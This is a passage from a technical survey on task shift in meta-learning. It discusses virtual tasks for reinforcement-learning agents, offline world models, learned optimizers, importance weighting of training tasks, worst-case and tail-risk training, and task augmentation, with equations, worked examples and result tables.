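$$d(T_i, T_j) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\,|R_i(s,a) - R_j(s,a)| + \eta\, W_2\big(P_i(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_j(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

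$R_i$ is the reward in task $i$, $P_i$ is the distribution of the next state, $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, and $\eta$ sets the weight on the dynamics. Training pushes the distance between two task vectors to equal $d$, so that, for example, the vectors for tasks with different target speeds line up in order of speed.

The method then mixes the vectors of $M$ training tasks into a *virtual task*, a technique it takes from an earlier method called LDM:

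$$z^\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i z_i, \qquad \alpha \sim \beta\,\mathrm{Dirichlet}(1, \dots, 1) - \frac{\beta - 1}{M}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$ they are all positive, so the virtual task lies between the real ones. A larger $\beta$ allows negative weights and lets the virtual task fall outside that range. For example, if two training tasks have target speeds of 0.25 and 3.25 and the vectors vary linearly with speed, the virtual speeds range from 0.25 to 3.25 with $\beta = 1$ and from −1.25 to 4.75 with $\beta = 2$.

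A decoder generates the experience for each virtual task. It takes states and actions from real tasks and predicts the reward and next state that the virtual task would produce. Two further training signals keep the generated experience usable. The encoder must recover the virtual task's vector from it, and a second network is trained to distinguish it from real experience, which pushes the decoder to make it realistic.

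Generated next states made the policy's value estimates too high, so Kim and colleagues replaced each one with a blend of 10% generated and 90% real. At meta-test, the agent also explores using virtual task vectors, whereas PEARL samples its vectors from a Gaussian. The virtual vectors extend the agent's search to areas between the training tasks.

In the two shifted reaching tests on the robot arm, TAVT beat the best competing method for each by 3 and 17 points. In the two shifted pushing tests, it tied in the first and led by 9 points in the second. Without a shift, it led by 1 point on reaching and tied on pushing. The improvement was largest where the test goals lay outside the training region. TAVT also used 10 million steps of experience, compared with 100 million for MAML, RL² and VariBAD.

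In the locomotion tests, cheetahs trained on speeds of 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 had test speeds from 0.75 to 2.75, at most 1.25 from the nearest training speed. The ant's test goals were 0.75 from the nearest training distance. On both, TAVT performed nearly as well as a version that had also trained on the test tasks. In a harder test, the ant trained on only two directions, 0° and 90°, and had to walk at 45°, 135° and 315°, the last two 45° outside the training range. TAVT did best on this test, and the other methods struggled.

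Most of these tasks fill gaps between training tasks along a dimension that training already varied, which suits a method that averages vectors. For the half-circle agent, a goal at the bottom would require extrapolation. If task vectors were simply the goals' coordinates, weighting the goals at the right end, the top and the left end by 1, −1 and 1 would give the bottom goal. The decoder would then have to predict rewards where no training task gave any. When Kim and colleagues removed the virtual tasks, or any of the losses that keep them realistic, performance fell clearly on both tasks where they tried it.

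### World models and conservative values for offline data

Agents often cannot explore during meta-training because experiments on real robots or patients cost too much. *Offline* meta-reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed dataset for each training task, which adds two more shifts.

The first concerns evidence about the task. In the data for a fast-running task, a well-trained agent is running fast, so an encoder can identify the task from the speed without using the rewards. At meta-test, the agent collects its own data before it knows how fast to run, so its speed indicates the wrong task. The second concerns actions that the datasets don't contain. The data can't correct value estimates for these actions, and the policy favors the actions with the highest estimates, including those that are high by mistake.

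*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaSTAR, which addresses each shift with a separate component. The first is a *world model*, a transformer that reads a compressed history of states, actions and rewards, predicts the next state and reward, and produces the task vector. These predictions require knowing how the task works, which should make the vector depend less on which policy collected the data. An extra loss pulls together vectors from the same task and pushes apart those from different tasks.

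The second component is a conservative value estimate. The world model reads a stretch of real experience and then continues it with imagined steps, in which the current policy chooses the actions. The value function $Q$ trains on real and imagined steps together by minimizing

$$\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}[Q] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[Q]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - y)^2\big],$$

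where $y$ is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The second term is ordinary value learning. The first lowers the value of what the policy would like to do in imagination and raises the value of what the data contain, so the policy avoids actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

Qian and colleagues compared MetaSTAR with four earlier offline methods on tasks split by goal into familiar and shifted ones. The table gives the return in the final test episode, averaged over three runs, with the best of the four earlier methods in each column. Higher returns are better.

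| Task | Familiar, best earlier | Familiar, MetaSTAR | Shifted, best earlier | Shifted, MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 200 | 269 | about 0 | 59 |
| Cheetah, speed | −68 | −53 | −110 | −107 |
| Cheetah, speed, sparse rewards | 240 | 269 | 135 | 142 |
| Point, hidden goal, sparse rewards | 17 | 36 | 10 | 7 |

MetaSTAR had the best score on all four familiar tasks, but under shift it clearly improved on earlier methods only for the ant. Even there, it kept less than a quarter of its return on the familiar task. On the two cheetah tasks, its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The task most similar to the search on the circle is the point with a hidden goal, where MetaSTAR's return fell from 36 to 7, behind two of the earlier methods. This may be because MetaSTAR trains the agent to avoid actions outside its data, which prepares it poorly to look for a goal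 in an unfamiliar place.

### Learned and classical optimizers

Searching for the minimum of an unknown function raises the same problem, because the points an optimizer chooses to evaluate determine what information it gets about the function. Classical algorithms follow fixed rules. Differential evolution, for example, keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them into new ones. A learned optimizer uses a policy, often trained by reinforcement learning on many functions, to adjust such rules during the run or to replace them.

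van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, write that learned policies fail on problems from a new distribution while classical algorithms remain robust. They cite Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MetaBox-v2*, a benchmark study of 15 learned and 5 classical optimizers. The learned ones trained on 8 artificial functions of 10 variables. The tests used 16 other functions from the same collection and four different suites: noisy functions of 30 variables, protein docking, flight paths for drones, and the tuning of machine learning settings.

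A learned method had the best result on 14 of the 16 related functions, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but 8 of the 15 learned methods ranked below all five classical ones. On the four other suites, differential evolution and a refinement of it called SHADE performed consistently, while almost all learned methods did well on some suites and badly on others. DEDDQN, which ranked second overall on the related functions, did poorly on protein docking.

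The original finding is therefore milder than the later summary. Ma and colleagues describe unstable performance and overfitting, not general failure, and in one of their tests a learned method transferred well. They took policies trained on functions of 10 variables and used them to set the 4,328 to 6,440 weights of a neural network controlling an ant robot. GLEET, whose policy is a transformer, matched or beat strong classical algorithms. LDE, which had ranked first on the related functions, and a third learned method did much worse as the number of weights grew. The suite allows only 2,500 evaluations, fewer than the number of weights, so the comparison measures early progress, not the quality of a finished solution.

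Smaller shifts reduce performance less. In *MetaBox* (2023), the first version of the benchmark, LDE lost only about 2% of its score when moved from noisy to noise-free functions.

The choice of robustness measure also matters. Ma and colleagues compute each method's average relative change in performance between its training suite and the others. Two of the learned methods, GLHF and LES, came out far ahead on this measure, although they ranked 16th and 19th of 20 on the related functions. The measure can favor methods that learned little from their training problems, because their performance has little room to drop on new ones.

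The policy of van der Schelling and colleagues only chooses which of four established optimizers runs next and for how long, so it cannot produce a bad search rule of its own. They trained it on 100 problems. On 100 held-out problems it beat all four optimizers except at the smallest budgets. On one unfamiliar suite it again beat all four, but only late in the run. On two others it did no better than switching among the same optimizers at random, which was still close to the best single optimizer. The four optimizers performed similarly on those two suites, so even perfect choices could not have helped much, and the results don't show how the policy would perform on an unfamiliar suite where a wrong choice makes the outcome much worse.

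## Reweighting training tasks to match the expected ones

People who deploy a meta-learner often know something about the tasks it will meet. A hospital, for example, knows roughly which patients it treats, even if most of the training data come from elsewhere. *Importance weighting* uses that knowledge in meta-training by giving more weight in the loss to tasks that are expected to be common at meta-test and less to those expected to be rare.

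### Why the density ratio is the right weight

Give each training task $T$ the *importance weight*

$$w(T) = \frac{p_{\text{te}}(T)}{p_{\text{tr}}(T)}.$$

For any fixed $\omega$, the expected weighted loss over training tasks is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{T \sim p_{\text{tr}}}\big[w(T)\,\ell_T(\omega)\big] = \int p_{\text{tr}}(T)\,\frac{p_{\text{te}}(T)}{p_{\text{tr}}(T)}\,\ell_T(\omega)\,dT = \int p_{\text{te}}(T)\,\ell_T(\omega)\,dT = R_{\text{te}}(\omega).$$

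The training density cancels, so the average weighted loss on a sample of training tasks is an unbiased estimate of the meta-test error. The cancellation requires $p_{\text{tr}}(T) > 0$ for every task that can occur at meta-test. If a learner trains only on sine waves and lines, no choice of weights gives an estimate of its error on parabolas.

If a learner infers the mode from the support set, weighting the training tasks changes its prior over modes. In the earlier example, lines were 999 times as common as quadratics in meta-training but the two were equally common at meta-test, so quadratics would get a weight of 500 and lines a weight of about 0.5. After weighted training, an ideal learner would no longer underestimate the probability of the quadratic.

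### What large weights cost

In the example on the line, 90% of the training tasks lie around −5 and 10% around +5, and the proportions reverse at meta-test. The weights are $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ for the mode around −5 and $0.9/0.1 = 9$ for the mode around +5. The best common start is the weighted average of the solutions,

$$0.9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9} \cdot (-5) + 0.1 \cdot 9 \cdot 5 = 4,$$

instead of −4, and the mean squared distance at meta-test falls from 74 to 10.

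The weights remove the whole effect of the shift, since training on the test mixture itself would do no better. For the penalty from sharing one start, they only determine which mode it falls on. They don't reduce it, since a learner with a separate start for each mode still has a distance of 1.

Weighting also makes the training set effectively smaller. A common measure is the *effective sample size*,

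$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted tasks that would give an equally reliable average. With 1,000 training tasks, 900 have a weight of 1/9 and 100 have a weight of 9. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 8,111, so the effective sample is about 123 tasks, or 12%.

For large samples this fraction is $1/(\chi^2 + 1)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution. It can shrink quickly as the number of task parameters grows. In the earlier example, where ten coefficients moved from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1, $\chi^2 + 1$ was 1,024, so only about one training task in a thousand would have any weight.

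A small effective sample matters more when the learner has more to estimate. The start on the line is a single number. With 1,000 weighted tasks, it would typically be off from 4 by about 0.13, compared with 0.10 if all 1,000 tasks came from the test mixture. A neural network would have to learn many parameters mainly from the 100 tasks around +5, and could overfit them.

Wrong weights can raise the error as much as the shift does. If the user weights the tasks for a reversal but the proportions stay as they were in training, the weighted start has an error of 74, compared with 10 for the unweighted one. If the modes turn out to be equally common, both starts have an error of 42.

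### Estimating the weights from unlabelled data

In practice, nobody knows the two densities. Sun and colleagues estimate their ratio in a method called Importance Weighted Meta-Learning. Besides the labelled training tasks, it needs unlabelled data from tasks like those expected at meta-test, such as microscope images for a learner that trains on ordinary photographs. The method has these steps:

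1. Train an encoder $g$ as a prototypical network on the training tasks, without weights.
2. Measure the similarity of two inputs by $k(x, x') = \exp\!\big(-\|g(x) - g(x')\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)$, which is 1 for identical encodings and close to 0 for distant ones.
3. Compute a distance $d$ between two tasks, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*. It is the average similarity within the first task, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two.
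4. Estimate how dense the test distribution is around a training task $T$ by adding up its closeness to the unlabelled tasks $T_j$:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{te}}(T) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{j} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{d(T, T_j)}{2h^2}\Big).$$

5. Estimate $\hat{p}_{\text{tr}}(T)$ in the same way from the training tasks, and divide to get the weight.
6. Train a new meta-learner, such as MAML or a prototypical network, and multiply each task's query loss by its weight.

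If two images from the same task have an average similarity of 0.8 and two images from different tasks have an average similarity of 0.5, the distance between the tasks is $0.8 + 0.8 - 2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.6$. Step 4 is *kernel density estimation*. The constant $Z$ makes the estimated densities sum to one, and $h$ determines how close two tasks must be for one to count as evidence about the other.

The distance uses only inputs, so the method assumes that tasks with similar inputs are similar overall. This is plausible for photographs, since tasks about birds contain pictures of birds. The assumption would fail for sine waves and lines measured at the same positions, because their inputs would look the same and every weight would be close to 1.

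Weighted Meta-Learning, an older method proposed by Cai and colleagues in 2020, handles one test task at a time. It weights the training tasks to bring them as close as possible to that task, by minimizing a bound on the difference between the two risks. The original version needs labelled data from the test task and works only for regression with certain losses. For their comparison, Sun and colleagues adapted it to classification by using their own distance between tasks, and gave it the same unlabelled data.

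### How much the estimated weights helped

To create a shift in miniImageNet, Sun and colleagues picked two of its 100 classes at random and formed two clusters, A and B, by assigning every other class to whichever of the two was closer in maximum mean discrepancy. Training and validation used all of A and a tenth of B. The test tasks came from 45% of B and the unlabelled data from the remaining 45%. They split Omniglot in the same way. For tieredImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they kept the standard split, which puts whole categories of objects in either training or test, and took the unlabelled data from 40 of the test classes.

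The table gives accuracy in percent. Tasks had 20 classes for Omniglot and 5 for the other two datasets, and both weighting methods trained prototypical networks.

| Dataset | Examples per class | Prototypical networks, no weights | Weighted Meta-Learning, adapted | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 31.0 | 31.7 | 34.4 |
| miniImageNet | 3 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 43.6 |
| Omniglot | 1 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 92.9 |
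| Omniglot | 3 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 97.1 |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 38.3 |
| tieredImageNet | 3 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 51.8 |

Each score is an average over only 30 test tasks. On miniImageNet with one example, the standard errors are about 3 points, so the 3.4-point gain is weak evidence. The 24-point gain on Omniglot is far too large to be noise.

The comparison still favours importance weighting in two ways. The unweighted learners had no unlabelled data from the test distribution, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the weights from that of the extra information. The shift on miniImageNet and Omniglot was also created by dividing the classes using maximum mean discrepancy, the measure on which the weights are based. A shift that this measure detects poorly would be a harder test.

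The experiments also met the coverage condition only loosely. If clusters A and B had 50 classes each, the miniImageNet training set would contain three or four classes from B, too few to form a five-class task from B alone. Every test task used only B classes that were absent from training. The weights could therefore only favour training tasks that resembled the test tasks, and the unbiasedness result does not strictly apply.

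The weights may have been mild. The paper shows two miniImageNet training tasks with weights of 1.324 and 0.816. The one with the higher weight has more animals and insects, which makes it more like the test task shown beside them. If half the training tasks had one of these weights and half the other, the effective sample would still be 95% of the full one. Mild weights keep the effective sample large, but they also change the training mix very little.

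Accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 34.4% to 32.5% with a simpler distance and to 32.9% with a simpler kernel, again within the margin of error. Sun and colleagues warn that the ratio becomes unstable when the estimated training density is close to zero, and suggest estimating the ratio directly. They also expect worse results if the unlabelled data and the test tasks come from different distributions.

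### Separate weights for every test task

Weighted Meta-Learning has to train a new model for each test task, which took 6.7 hours on miniImageNet, compared with 0.3 hours for importance weighting. In principle, the extra training lets each test task start close to its own mode, which a single set of weights can't do. On the line, weights chosen for a task near +5 would give nearly all the emphasis to training tasks around +5, and weights for a task near −5 would give it to those around −5. The error would then be near 1 instead of 10. This works only if the mode can be identified from the test task's data, as modulation also requires.

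Mäkinen and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that avoids retraining. During meta-training, it places every task in a space meant to capture the mechanism behind the task's data. For a new task, it infers the task's position in that space and builds a prior that emphasizes training tasks with a similar mechanism. Predictions for a patient with type 2 diabetes would then draw mostly on tasks with the same underlying cause, even if other tasks involved similar symptoms.

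### Learning the weights from validation tasks

Weights can also come from a small set of labelled tasks that resemble the test tasks. Killamsetty, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Nested Bi-level Optimization Framework for Robust Few Shot Learning*, built a version of MAML that treats the weights as parameters to learn. In each iteration, the method takes a trial step on the weighted training loss, measures the loss on the validation tasks, adjusts the weights to lower it, and then takes the real step with the new weights. In the simplified version without second derivatives, the weight of task $i$ changes by

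$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + c \sum_{j} \nabla \mathcal{L}_j^{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. A task gains weight if its gradient points the same way as the gradients of the validation tasks, so that a step on the task also lowers the validation loss. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues measured the same kind of effect between tasks with their loss ratio, but did not use it to choose weights.

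The experiments used 20,000 training tasks, a mixture of miniImageNet tasks and foreign tasks made from pictures of house numbers. All test tasks came from miniImageNet. The table shows accuracy in percent with five classes and three examples per class.

| Share of foreign training tasks | MAML | Learned weights | MAML without the foreign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55.41 | 57.12 | 57.73 |
| 60% | 53.93 | 55.66 | 55.29 |
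| 90% | 44.10 | 52.16 | 54.38 |

Reweighting could add little accuracy when few training tasks were foreign. When 90% were foreign, the learned weights recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy that MAML lost to those tasks. The exact importance weights would be 0 for foreign tasks and 10 for the others, while the learned weights were mostly between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 5, respectively. The modulated learner of Vuorio and colleagues scored below MAML at all three shares of foreign tasks, with 41.56% accuracy at the highest share, so a method for several useful modes did not help when one mode was irrelevant to the test tasks.

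The amount of validation data mattered more than the paper suggests. With 30% foreign tasks and three examples per class, reducing the validation set from 2,000 tasks to 200 lowered accuracy from 57.12% to 54.91%, slightly below plain MAML. With five examples per class, the size of the validation set made almost no difference. When 90% of the training tasks are foreign, there are as many validation tasks in the set of 2,000 as useful training tasks, so a fairer baseline would have trained on the validation tasks directly. Learning the weights took 1.7 times as long as ordinary MAML.

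### When a network stops responding to weights

Importance weights affect the result when the learner has to trade some tasks off against others, as it does when choosing one initialization for all of them. A network large enough to fit all the training tasks has no such trade-off, so the weights have little effect. A loss near zero stays near zero when multiplied by any moderate weight.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that in ordinary classification, importance weights influence deep networks early in training, but the influence fades if the network can separate the training classes. Batch normalization and L2 regularization, which penalizes large network weights, restored part of the influence, but dropout did not. They consider this an odd way to control the weighting, since nobody knows how much regularization produces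 the intended emphasis. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and reports the same fading and difference between L2 regularization and dropout. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes alternatives for deep networks, including importance tempering, which aims to improve the decision boundary directly.

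These studies weighted examples within one classification problem, but the same reasoning applies to tasks. The weights stop influencing a meta-learner once it predicts every training task's query set perfectly. This cannot happen when support sets are ambiguous, because even an ideal learner has some loss on them. Meta-learners for images can overfit a small set of training classes, and the weights may then lose their effect. Sun and colleagues used batch normalization and early stopping, which should both help preserve that effect.

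### Weights that address other problems

Some methods weight tasks to prevent overfitting rather than to handle task shift. *Meta-learning with an Adaptive Task Scheduler* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) deals with noisy tasks and with training sets that have few tasks. In its drug-discovery data, faulty measurements give some tasks the same activity value for every compound. A small network, the scheduler, sets the probability of choosing each task based on the query loss after adaptation and how well the gradients on the support and query sets agree. When the loss is high, agreeing gradients point to a hard but useful task, whereas conflicting gradients may mean the labels are wrong.

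The scheduler learns by trial and error, with accuracy on validation tasks as its reward. It learned to prefer tasks with low losses when some tasks were noisy, and tasks with high losses when there were few tasks. It improved on other schedulers by up to 13% on miniImageNet and 18% on the drug data. Because its reward depends on the validation tasks, it could probably adapt to task shift if those tasks came from the test distribution, but the experiments were not designed to test this.

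*Task Weighting in Meta-learning with Trajectory Optimisation* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) addresses imbalance among the training tasks. The method chooses the task weights that most reduce the unweighted loss over the next several batches. It needs no validation tasks, but it still optimises for the training distribution, so it doesn't correct a shift. On miniImageNet with one example per class, it raised MAML's accuracy from 48.70% to 51.55% and prototypical networks' accuracy from 49.42% to 51.05%. Training MAML this way took 38 GPU-hours instead of 5.

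### Similarity to the test tasks and diversity

Sampling for diversity also reweights the training tasks, but without using information about the test tasks. On the line, giving both modes equal weight would move the common start to 0, which helps if the proportions reverse at test time and hurts if they stay the same.

*Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, the earthquake study, provides evidence of this from real and simulated recordings. It arranged the training tasks in a tree by similarity and gave each task the weight $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of branchings between the root and the task. For example, if one task splits off at the first branching and two others at the second, they get weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. To measure similarity, the study trained a separate network on each task and compared how pairs of networks represented the same recordings.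 Networks trained on one task did better on another when the two tasks were more similar by this measure.

Diverse sampling lowered the average similarity between the training mix and the simulated test tasks and raised it for the real earthquakes, which matches the changes in accuracy described earlier. But two ways of sampling, two test sets and two closely related meta-learners provide little evidence for a general rule. The similarity measure is also incomplete. By that measure, the real earthquakes were moderately similar to the simulated signals, yet the learners adapted to them much more slowly.

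Azizian and Hasan tested task weighting on transformers that learn from examples in their context. They weighted the pretraining tasks so that all values in the observed range counted about equally, which gives extreme tasks more influence. This improved predictions slightly for linear regression under large shifts. For the randomly fluctuating quantities, it helped somewhat with Student-*t* priors when the shift was large and made practically no difference with generalized normal priors. Weights can only emphasize extreme tasks already in the pretraining sample, whereas a prior with heavier tails produces more of them.

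## Preparing for tasks that cannot be foreseen

Importance weights require at least a rough idea of the meta-test tasks. Without one, a designer can train the learner for the least favourable mix of tasks, give it a wider range of training tasks, or add a check for unfamiliar tasks.

### Training for the worst case

In the example on the line, 90% of the training tasks are around −5 and 10% around +5, so ordinary training puts the shared start at −4. Its error is 2 on the common mode and 82 on the rare one, which averages to 10 on the training mix and 74 if the proportions reverse.

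Worst-case training minimizes the larger of the two modes' errors instead of their average. Moving the starting point to the right lowers the error on the rare mode and raises it on the common one until, at 0, both errors are 26. The error is then 26 for any mix of the two modes.

Whether the cautious start is worth using depends on how far the proportions of the modes might shift. If a share $s$ of the meta-test tasks lies around +5, the start at −4 has an error of $2 + 80s$, which exceeds the cautious start's 26 once $s$ is above 0.3. The cautious start therefore has the lower average error only if the rare mode more than triples its share. It also makes sense when failing on one group is unacceptable whatever the average, as in a fingerprint reader that must work for everyone. A learner that can recognize a task's mode and has a start for each mode doesn't need this compromise.

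Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, whose later work on hard and easy tasks appeared above, turned this idea into a training method. In *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020), they sort the training tasks into $n$ groups and minimize the largest group loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{i}\; F_i(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{p}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, F_i(\theta).$$

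$F_i$ is the average query loss on group $i$ after MAML's inner step, and $p$ ranges over all ways of dividing the probability among the groups. The two sides are equal because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. Training alternates between the two players:

1. Start with equal probabilities $p_i$.
2. Draw a batch of groups and one task from each, adapt to the support sets and compute the query losses.
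3. Take a gradient step on $\theta$, with each loss multiplied by its $p_i$.
4. Raise each $p_i$ in proportion to its loss, then adjust the probabilities so that they again sum to one.

Their guarantee for new tasks covers only new proportions of the training groups. If a new group lies elsewhere, the cautious start can be better or worse than the ordinary one. For tasks around +15, the error is 226 from 0 and 362 from −4, but for tasks around −15 it is 226 from 0 and 122 from −4.

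A less drastic version limits how far the task mix may move. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) defines the risk of a transformer that learns in context as its worst error over all task distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the expected one. In the example on the line, if the rare mode's share can rise to at most 40%, the best start is −1, which gives an error of 19 on the training mix and at most 25 on any mix within that limit.

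### Averaging over the worst tasks

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, minimize the average loss over the worst fraction of tasks. This quantity is the *conditional value at risk*. With $\ell_T$ as the loss on task $T$ and $1-\alpha$ as the fraction, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\xi}\; \Big[\xi + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_T \max(\ell_T - \xi,\, 0)\Big],$$

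where the best $\xi$ is the loss that separates the worst tasks from the rest. If five tasks have losses of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, the worst 40% average 7, and $\xi = 6$ gives $6 + \frac{1}{0.4} \cdot \frac{2}{5} = 7$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\alpha$ close to 1 gives worst-case training.

The algorithm adapts to every task in a batch, estimates $\xi$ from the batch's query losses, discards the tasks below it and updates the shared parameters on the rest. On the line, with a Gaussian spread inside each mode, the choice of fraction gives a range of compromises:

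| Training minimizes | Start | Error, training mix | Error, reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tasks | −4 | 10 | 74 |
| Average over the worst half | −3.7 | 10 | 69 |
| Average over the worst fifth | −1.3 | 17 | 38 |
| The worse of the two modes | 0 | 26 | 26 |

The worst half hardly changes anything here, because most of it still consists of tasks around −5.

The next table compares the methods' experimental results. In the sine-wave test, most training amplitudes were between 0.1 and 1.05 and a few were between 4.95 and 5, while test amplitudes covered the whole range from 0.1 to 5. In the image tests, learners saw one example of each class and had to tell apart 20 characters from one new alphabet in Omniglot or five classes in miniImageNet. Tail-risk training used the worst 30% of tasks for sine waves and the worst half for images. In the table, "Worst" means the worst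 group of test tasks.

| Test | Ordinary MAML | Worst-case | Tail-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, 5 points, average error | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Sine waves, 5 points, worst error | 3.89 | 2.82 | 2.91 |
| Sine waves, 10 points, average error | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Sine waves, 10 points, worst error | 2.57 | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Omniglot, average accuracy | 67.6% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| Omniglot, worst accuracy | 49.7% | 58.4% | 51.0% |
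| miniImageNet, average accuracy | 46.6% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| miniImageNet, worst accuracy | 44.7% | 45.9% | 47.1% |

Wang and colleagues' table lists the worst five-point error of worst-case training as 2.28, but the original paper has 2.82. With the original figure, the two cautious methods perform equally well on the worst sine waves.

Tail-risk training neglects most tasks, yet it lowered even the average error, probably because the task mix shifted between training and test. Large amplitudes are the hard tasks, and they were rare in training but common in the test, so emphasizing hard tasks made the training mix more like the test mix. About four-fifths of the test amplitudes fell in the gap between the two training ranges, where the 2020 guarantee doesn't apply. The cautious methods did well there anyway, but they could have done worse than the other methods if the new tasks had been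 easy.

The Omniglot comparison also favours worst-case training because the two methods sampled alphabets differently. Ordinary MAML chose alphabets in proportion to the number of different 20-character tasks they contain. An alphabet with 40 characters has about 138 billion such tasks and one with 22 characters has 231, so MAML almost never trained on small alphabets. Worst-case training gave every alphabet an equal chance from the start. Sampling alphabets equally in MAML might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

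Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, estimate $\xi$ from a smoothed curve through the batch's losses instead of reading it directly from the batch. Gains over the 2023 version were mostly small. On miniImageNet, for example, accuracy was 49.9% against 49.4%. When a point robot had to reach a goal, the average return improved from −21.1 with MAML to −19.2, but the gain on the worst half of the goals was within the margin of error. Tail-risk training also improved average and worst-half accuracy when they applied it to CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions. The method needs more memory and time because, with $\alpha = 0.5$, it evaluates two tasks for every one it trains on.

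*Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) applies the same objective to learning how physical systems respond to inputs.

### When one task dominates

Worst-case training is sensitive to bad data. Suppose every training task on the line forms its own group, the leftmost solution is −7, and a recording error puts one solution at 25. Worst-case training then puts the starting point halfway between them, at 9, where the error on the ordinary training mix is 179. With 1,000 training tasks, the same mistake would move the average-case starting point by only 0.03.

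Unsolvable tasks harm worst-case training in a different way. Suppose a third group has random labels and a loss of 100 from any start. Every start between about −4.9 and 4.9 then has a worst-case loss of 100, so the objective can't distinguish good starts from bad ones in that range. The algorithm moves its probability to the third group and neglects the other two. Tail-risk training reduces this effect but still uses part of each selected batch on such tasks.

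The remedy is to compare the learner's loss with the best achievable loss on the same task. The hopeless group then has a gap of zero, and worst-case training on the line returns to 0. *RAD-TFM* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2026) does this for tabular transformers such as TabPFN. The best achievable loss on a generated table is unknown, so the paper substitutes the lowest loss among seven conventional learners, including random forests and boosted trees. The true gap is at least as large as this estimate, so a positive estimate always shows room for improvement. But if all seven learners fail on some learnable kind of table, the estimate misses the weakness.

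### Making new tasks

Both kinds of cautious training only change the emphasis on existing tasks, while task augmentation makes new tasks from them. Ordinary augmentation changes the input and keeps the label, for example by rotating a photograph of a cat. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* proposes adding noise to the labels instead and leaving the inputs unchanged. One earlier task was to estimate how far an object has turned from its standard position. Adding the same random angle, such as 40 degrees, to every label in that task's support and query sets creates a new task with a different standard position. The same picture then has different correct answers in different tasks, so the network can't memorize the answer and has to infer it from the support set.

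*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) instead trains on mixed examples and, for classification, adds a step called Channel Shuffle. This step replaces a random subset of the network's internal features for one class with the matching features of another class. It replaces the same subset in the support and query sets, so the made-up class is consistent within the task.

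These methods help most against overfitting to too few training tasks. They help less against task shift because they build each new task from old ones. Averaging a task at −5 with one at +5 can fill the gap between the modes but never produces a task at +15. The virtual tasks that Kim and colleagues use for agents can go slightly beyond the range of the training tasks because they allow negative weights. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* describes the same limit in traffic-light control, where an earlier project had used a generative network to enlarge the training data. The 2025 paper notes that the generated traffic resembles the existing data and so covers few larger shifts, and it suggests rewarding the generator for traffic that is hard to adapt to.

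### Training a generator of hard tasks

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, built such a generator for tasks that a few numbers describe, like the amplitude and phase of a sine wave. A *normalizing flow*, a network that computes an invertible function, turns numbers drawn from an initial distribution $p_0$ into the numbers of a new task. Because the function is invertible, the probability of each generated task can be calculated exactly. The generator $\phi$ and the learner $\theta$ train against each other:

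$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p_\phi}\big[\ell_T(\theta)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\phi) \le \delta.$$

The learner takes a gradient step on a batch of generated tasks. The generator then raises the probability of tasks whose loss was above the batch average and lowers it for the others. The divergence becomes infinite if the generator gives zero probability to tasks that are possible under $p_0$, so limiting the divergence to $\delta$ prevents the generator from excluding part of the range. Without the limit, the generator produced only a narrow range of sine waves, and the learner then failed on the initial distribution.

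The table shows mean squared errors for sine waves, with five points, and for a pendulum of unknown mass and length, with ten observations. The initial tasks come from a uniform distribution over the task parameters.

| Test tasks | MAML | Tail-risk | Hard-task generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, initial | 0.499 | 0.479 | 0.459 |
| Sine waves, generated | 0.508 | 0.499 | 0.405 |
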